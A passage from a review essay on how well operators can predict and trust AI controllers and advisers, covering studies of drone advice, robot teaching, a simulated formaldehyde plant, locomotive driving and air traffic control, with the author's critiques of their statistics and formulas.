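| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who saw forecasts followed significantly more of the advice, found more treasure and moved faster than either of the other groups. But they trusted the drones significantly less than people who saw probabilities, and found the reasons harder to interpret. If plant managers chose between these two messages by asking operators which they trusted more, they would pick probabilities, which operators follow less.

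The forecasts did well because the drones gave good advice, so people who followed it more often also found more treasure. Participants who read a forecast that one path would lead to treasure in fewer moves could only accept or reject it, whereas those who saw the probabilities could compare them with their own idea of where to look. Luebbers measured how often people followed the drones' recommendations but not whether people could predict the next one.

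People may also disobey a rule when nobody has told them the reason for it. In an experiment with 20 students, each participant fetched parts from bins around a room while a small drone flew between the bins. Participants wore a headset that coloured the floor, and were told to walk only on blue. Some shared the room with the drone and others took turns with it. The experimenters scripted all the floor colours and, at one point, made the path back to the participant's table disappear for 60 seconds.

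Five of the 20 walked back across the forbidden areas. One said, "It seemed like there was a glitch so I broke the rule." Another reasoned that they could move faster than the drone. With so few people, the true rate among similar students could be from about 9% to 49%. All 20 said they felt safe, so their answers gave no sign that a quarter of them would break the safety rule. The staff who approached the stopped haul trucks in Western Australia had also found a plausible explanation for a machine's behaviour, which turned out to be wrong.

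Eleven participants wanted to know more about the drone's intentions and priorities. A message such as "The drone will cross here in 40 seconds" might have persuaded some to wait. But as Luebbers points out, others might have used it to decide they had time to cross. A plant should not depend only on a rule where breaking it could kill someone. It also needs sensors that stop the machine.

### People who teach the machine

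When the operator gives the rule, the mismatch can arise during the lesson. An operator might use three oily blanks to demonstrate that the arm should pick oily blanks without nudging them. If all three are also grey, the controller may learn to stop nudging grey blanks instead. The operator will then expect the arm to nudge a clean grey blank, but it won't.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to measure this mismatch. They asked 150 people online to teach a virtual robot a puzzle in which shapes, colours and sizes must not repeat within a row or column. In each of up to 25 lessons, the participant showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach in at most ten words. The robot ignored the text and followed a fixed rule. For example, three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three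 different shapes taught it "unique shapes". This rule is much simpler than training a network, but participants had to discover how it worked.

A language model matched the typed intention to a list of concepts, and a program calculated a mismatch score for each lesson:

S = 1 − (number of concepts both intended and learned) / (number of concepts learned).

The score was 1 if the robot learned nothing. One group of 50 saw feedback based on the average score so far, another was told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last lesson, and a third group got no such feedback. All three groups also saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every fifth lesson.

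On average, the robot learned 10.5 of the 13 concepts with the mismatch score, 9.5 with the simpler feedback and 8.9 with no feedback. The advantage over no feedback is clear (p = 0.003). The advantage over the simpler feedback is significant only because Richter and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

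The formula also contradicts one of Richter and colleagues' own examples, in which a participant wants to teach different shapes and colours but the robot learns only different colours. They give this a score of 0.5. The robot learned one concept, which the participant intended, so the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. To get 0.5, they would have to divide by the number of concepts intended. As printed, the formula gives a perfect score to any teacher who claims to be teaching everything, because whatever the robot learns will be on their list.

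The feedback probably did not improve people's mental models. Participants who saw the mismatch score rated the correctness of their own model of how the robot learns at an average of 2.06 out of 5, slightly lower than the other groups. They also said they did not understand how the score was calculated. One reason may be that the score was averaged over all the lessons, so even a perfect 20th lesson could lower it by no more than 0.05. The participants may have taught better because they stopped repeating lessons that went wrong, without knowing why those lessons had failed.

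The researchers could have tested more directly whether the feedback improved people's expectations. All three groups typed their intentions, which are close to predictions, since someone who types "unique colours" presumably expects the robot to learn it. If the feedback had improved expectations, mismatch scores should have fallen further in the group that received it than in the other groups. The paper reports how many concepts the robot learned but does not compare the groups' mismatch scores.

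Luebbers describes another way to give a machine a rule. A person teaches a robot a skill by demonstration, sees the learned skill in the workspace through a headset, and adds constraints to it. At the press, the operator could see the arm's path before it moved and add a rule to keep it below the guard rail. This avoids the grey-blank problem when the operator can state or draw the rule. It is less useful for knowledge the operator has never put into words, such as how the press sounds before it sticks.

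### When the instructor is wrong

RARE requires the robot to have a complete and correct reward function. In a real plant, the operator may know something the engineers left out of it. Suppose the press starts to receive coated blanks, and nudging scratches one in four of them. A scratch costs 10 to repair, so the expected cost is 2.5, and the value of nudging falls from 0.79 to −1.71. Picking straight away is still worth −1.1, which is now better, so the operator takes over from the arm and picks.

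RARE has no hypothesis in which the operator knows more than the robot. Its closest explanation is that the operator doesn't know how bad a jam is, so the arm explains jams to someone who has cleared dozens of them. The operator may learn to ignore the arm's messages, or may give in and let it scratch the parts. SPEAR has the same weakness, since it also attributes every poor choice to a mistaken reward function.

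Both methods also assume that people reason well from what they know. Luebbers, whose own program makes the same assumption, notes that people take mental shortcuts and settle for good-enough choices, and that personality may affect how far they comply. If a tired operator forgets to check for overlapping blanks, a short reminder would be more useful than a lesson about the cost of jams, but a controller that models only one cause of error cannot determine when to give that reminder.

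Bad advice does more damage the more persuasive it is. Let r be the share of decisions in which the controller's advice is right, and h the share that people would get right by themselves. If they follow good and bad advice equally often, raising compliance from 73% to 83%, as in the treasure hunt, changes the share of correct decisions by

0.10 × (r − h).

With r = 0.9 and h = 0.6, people make the right decision 3 percentage points more often. If a fault reduces r to 0.3, they make it 3 points less often.

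Luebbers replies that guidance should vary with the controller's competence or confidence. When the controller is likely to be right, it should give a forecast that people will follow quickly. When it is less sure, it should show the evidence and make people think, or leave the decision to them. One way to estimate confidence is to check whether the controller's estimates of future reward have stopped changing. The treasure hunt experiment supports part of this proposal, because people who saw probabilities took longer over their moves and followed less of the advice. But the drones were competent, so the experiment did not test whether showing the evidence helps people reject bad advice.

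A controller can also be confident and wrong. When the conveyor robot's feed sensor fails and always reads "off", the controller is in a state it has met many times, so its estimates may be stable. It would then give the operator a confident instruction to leave the part alone. With the coated blanks, the controller's estimates would also be stable, because its reward function doesn't account for scratches. Varying the guidance with confidence helps when the controller lacks information and its estimates reflect this, but not when it has false information or the wrong objective.

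A safer controller would state its evidence with any important instruction, however confident it is. "Leave the part, because the feed is off" takes a second longer to say than "Leave the part", but the operator can check it against the moving belt. Luebbers also suggests letting people correct the machine, such as by marking areas of a shared map where they think searching would waste time. The operator at the press could similarly tell the controller about the scratches.

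Operators can also be wrong. If a controller accepted every correction, an operator who was tired of waiting for the nudge could make it pick overlapping blanks. Before a new rule takes effect, engineers could test it on recorded states or in a simulator and show the operator the result, such as one jam in every ten overlapping picks. An operator who still wanted the rule because of the scratches would then have to give that reason, and the engineers would learn what the reward function had left out.

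## Simulator trials with trained operators

Engineers can use a simulator to test an operator's rule, and researchers can use one to study operators by giving them a realistic fault and an AI adviser without putting a plant at risk. These trials are closer to industrial work than stacking blocks or playing Minesweeper, though their participants range from chemical engineering students to air traffic controllers with 36 years of experience. In most trials, the machine gave advice and a person stayed in control. The researchers usually measured workload, awareness or agreement with the advice, and seldom asked participants to predict what the machine would do.

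### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI decision-support system in the simulated control room of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The participants were chemical engineering graduate students with some knowledge of process control. The paper reports 47 participants, but its two groups, of 23 and 25, add up to 48.

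Each participant dealt with three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, automatic control failed for the nitrogen that maintains pressure in the methanol tank, and the participant had to set the flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The hardest was a cooling fault that nobody could repair from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms came in.

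Both groups had on-screen written procedures for every alarm. One group also had a suggestion box, which gave the probable cause, a shortened procedure and the exact setting to enter, sometimes before the alarm sounded.

Two programs produced this advice. The first was an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links causes, decisions and outcomes. The researchers built it from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, so it was not learned. It recommended the action a with the highest expected utility,

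EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) P(h|e),

where the sum runs over the possible conditions h of the plant, e is the evidence from the instruments, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a in condition h. Suppose the readings suggest an 80% chance that the automatic valve control has failed. Switching to manual costs 1 in any case, and leaving a failed control alone costs 20. Switching has an expected utility of −1 and leaving it −16, so the diagram recommends switching.

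The diagram gave a range of values, such as a flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and a neural network then supplied the exact figure. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the plant's readings moved away from their targets. If the network's figure was outside the diagram's range, the box showed only the range, which protected participants from the network's worst suggestions.

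Participants with the suggestion box recovered from faults faster, had fewer alarms and kept closer to the prescribed settings. However, the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The participants with the box also had lower situation awareness, as the paper's results and discussion report, although its abstract and conclusion state that awareness increased.

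An earlier 2024 analysis from the same project also found a decrease. The plant, the faults and the group sizes match, so the two papers appear to describe the same experiment and should not count as independent evidence. The earlier analysis is clearer about which differences could be due to chance. The adviser significantly shortened reaction times for the two nitrogen faults but not for the cooling fault. Participants who had it were less frustrated, but their overall workload was not significantly lower. Questions asked during the sessions showed a significant loss of awareness, whereas a questionnaire afterwards showed no difference, so people may not notice that they are following the plant less closely.

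The adviser may have helped less with the cooling fault because its recommended setting kept swinging up and down. If a recommendation swings 5 degrees either side of its average once a minute, someone who enters each value 10 seconds late will be up to 5 degrees off. A participant who could predict the swing could enter the next value on time. Abbas and colleagues suggest making the network allow for human delay, or letting it take control once the operator agrees.

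The researchers also measured how far each participant's settings were from the network's recommendations. Because participants had already seen the recommendations, this measures compliance rather than the ability to predict what the network would recommend. The researchers treated the recommendations as ideal and did not test bad advice, so it is unknown whether participants with reduced awareness would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

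After the sessions, Abbas and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of observations. The model used the plant readings, the alarms and the participant's actions to predict who would fail to handle the cooling fault, with a reported accuracy of 95.8%. The researchers identified which of its three hidden states corresponded to failure by checking which participants had failed, so the accuracy needs to be confirmed with new participants. The model could be used to warn a supervisor that an operator is struggling, but it does not help the operator predict what the machine will do.

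### Driving strategies that engineers would recognise

An adviser might be easier to predict if it acted as an experienced operator would. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *The Expert Locomotive Engineer's Mental Model* (2021) describes an attempt by researchers from General Electric and MIT to lay the groundwork for such a system in freight trains. They wanted to build expert engineers' driving strategies into the automation so that an engineer could predict, for example, how it would change the train's speed.

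To find out what those strategies were, the researchers paired expert engineers with people who knew very little about railways. Five pairs, plus one in a pilot study, drove two routes in a cab simulator, with the expert at the controls on one and the novice on the other. The researchers blocked the driver's view of the track, so the driver had to rely on the other person for information. This made the experts say aloud what they would normally look for.

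When the expert was driving, 68% of the exchanges the researchers classified by meaning were checks on whether some condition held. The experts had usually planned when to slow down and were watching for the milepost, signal or gradient that would trigger the plan. These conditions are much like the predicates in Hayes and Shah's policy explanations, so a message such as "I will start braking at the next milepost" would probably suit how engineers already think.

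The researchers had built a prototype speed controller that labelled parts of its plan with goals such as "save fuel" and "go fast", but nobody drove with the automation in this study. They left testing the prototype to a second study. The report does not describe any part of the prototype as learned.

An engineer who recognises a controller's strategy can use an existing mental model. Explaining an unfamiliar policy means teaching the engineer a new model, which may be hard to recall under pressure. But familiar behaviour can reduce performance, as with Kulkarni and colleagues' explicable plans, because a controller that imitates people is limited to methods that engineers would use.

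Suppose train engineers usually slow from 60 to 30 miles an hour a full mile before a speed restriction begins. A controller that copies them loses a minute at every restriction, because that mile takes two minutes instead of one. A controller that brakes as late as it safely can saves most of that minute, but an engineer who expects earlier braking may think it has missed the restriction and take over. The early braking may also have a purpose that the designers don't know about, such as allowing for wet rails.

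Imitation also requires experts to agree on how to drive, but they differed greatly in speed, in where they began to brake and in which brakes they used. If half of engineers start braking three miles before a restriction and the other half one mile before, a controller trained on the average will start at two miles and surprise both groups. The Federal Railroad Administration report suggests letting engineers adjust the driving profile to their own preferences.

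### Air traffic controllers and familiar advice

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested whether it matters if advice matches an individual's own method. They recruited 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two because of faulty data. The participants first solved 36 simulated conflicts, each with two aircraft on course to collide at the same altitude. Some weeks later, they supervised a program that detected conflicts and suggested a new heading for one of the aircraft.

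The suggestion followed the participant's own usual solution, the group's usual solution, or a solution optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. The researchers trained a neural network on the group's solutions from the earlier session. They had too little data to train one for each person, so they derived the personal suggestions from patterns in that person's solutions. For the optimised suggestions, they used reinforcement learning to tune a hand-written avoidance method to keep the aircraft apart with as small a detour as possible. The display showed the suggested heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written reason.

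How closely the advice matched people's preferences affected whether they accepted it and how much they agreed with it. With the optimised advice, the distance it would leave between the aircraft was particularly important, and air traffic controllers responded more favourably when that distance was close to the margin they preferred. Their experience seems to have given them firm expectations about both how to solve a conflict and whether the solution is safe.

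Westin and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation in which 16 air traffic controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions as advice. The controllers accepted this advice more often than other advice and responded to it faster.

Another paper from the same project, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, sorts machines by whether they match the operator's approach and whether they make their reasons clear. A machine that does both is "perfect", and one that explains an unfamiliar solution is "peculiar". In this scheme, a machine that matches the operator's approach is "doing the right thing". But if an operator habitually leaves a needlessly wide margin between aircraft, personalised advice would reproduce the longer detours that result.

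Participants gave their ratings after seeing each suggestion. One question was whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have, so it measured agreement with the suggestion, not whether they could have predicted it.

Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, compared three ways of presenting a solution to an air traffic conflict. The 21 participants were instructors and former air traffic controllers, or students about to start work. The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of routes, keeps mostly the best ones and varies them to look for better ones. It ran a new search for each conflict rather than using a learned policy. Participants saw the solution alone, with a heat map of safe and dangerous routes, or as a storyboard that also showed alternatives. They rated two statements from 1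 to 5.

| Statement and difficulty of the conflict | Solution alone | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| "The solution was easy to understand", hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

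The extra displays made the solution seem harder to understand without making the reason for it any clearer. People trained in air traffic control may already see why turning an aircraft left avoids a collision, so a heat map mainly gives them more to read. The averages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests they come from only nine people. Hurter and colleagues distinguish describing a system from enabling people to predict its results, and say their displays aim only to describe it.

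### Electricity and railway control rooms

Trials with grid and railway operators are less advanced. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) reports that AI advice in grid control rooms is still at a very early stage, and describes one of the first deployed tools, GridOptions, which leaves the operator in full control. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a joint article by researchers and network operators, reports that there are few real examples of people and AI systems learning from each other.

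The article's account of present practice suggests that recognisable advice would be hard to define for a power grid. When a line is overloaded, engineers can change the grid's connections, alter generation, limit consumption or use batteries. They rely on experience to find a solution by hand, then check it in a simulation. Two engineers could reasonably choose different solutions, so an adviser that imitated one might surprise the other.

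Operators also have limited time to deal with a surprise. Mussi and colleagues define the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a remedy takes 10 minutes to work, the operator has 5 minutes to decide. A familiar recommendation might take one minute to check, while an unfamiliar one could require several simulations. The operator might reject better advice because there is no time to understand it.

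AI4REALNET, a European project on electricity, railway and air traffic control, has built some of the systems needed for such trials. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary on the European Union's research website, covers the year to September 2025. By then the project had trained reinforcement learning agents for grids and railways and prepared 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The summary gives no results from trials with operators. It reports that an agent trained by imitation outperformed deep reinforcement learning agents, so imitation does not always reduce performance. It does not specify whether the agent imitated people or another program, and an engineer would not necessarily find its actions familiar if it had copied a program.

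### Trained and untrained participants

Among these trials, the closest to a prediction test used people without relevant training. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two online studies with 90 people each. Participants decided whether a probe should land on Mars, using advice that the researchers had scripted but presented as coming from an AI. The advice was always right in one study. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants had not been told about.

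Some participants first saw information about the weather, navigation satellites and the probe's angle of entry, and some of them also had to answer questions about it. Others saw only the proposed trajectory. All of them gave their own judgement before seeing the adviser's. Those with the background information made better decisions and were better at recognising when the adviser would be wrong. The study suggests that some knowledge of the situation helps, even if nobody explains how the adviser works.

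Trained operators have much more of this knowledge, but they also have preferred methods. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants more familiar with industry tended to prefer the written procedures to the AI's advice, while the least experienced tended to follow the advice. This evidence is weak because the paper gives details for only six people. One of them relied on the procedures and failed, yet gave the AI a higher trust rating than a participant who had followed its advice. The researchers think this person believed the advice would have worked.

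None of these trials asked trained and untrained people to predict the same machine, so any comparison between them is indirect. Plant knowledge could plausibly make an operator right more often and also more badly surprised. Suppose a machine has four possible actions. Someone without plant knowledge gives each a probability of 25%. A trained operator gives 85% to the action that he or she would take and 5% to each of the others. If the machine takes the operator's preferred action 40% of the time, the operator's best guess is right 40% of the time, and the untrained person's only 25%. But the average logarithm of the probability given to the machine's actual action, which Menkes and colleagues used to score predictions, is

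0.4 × ln 0.85 + 0.6 × ln 0.05 ≈ −1.86

for the operator, and ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 for the untrained person. A score closer to zero is better, so the operator does worse by this measure because of being so confident when wrong. The operator would do better on both measures if the machine took the preferred action more than about 57% of the time.

The two groups therefore probably need different training. An untrained person has to learn what the controller does in both ordinary and unusual situations. A trained operator can already predict much of what a sensible controller would do, and would benefit most from seeing where this one departs from normal practice. Engineers could find some of these situations by running the controller on recorded states and comparing its actions with those of experienced operators.
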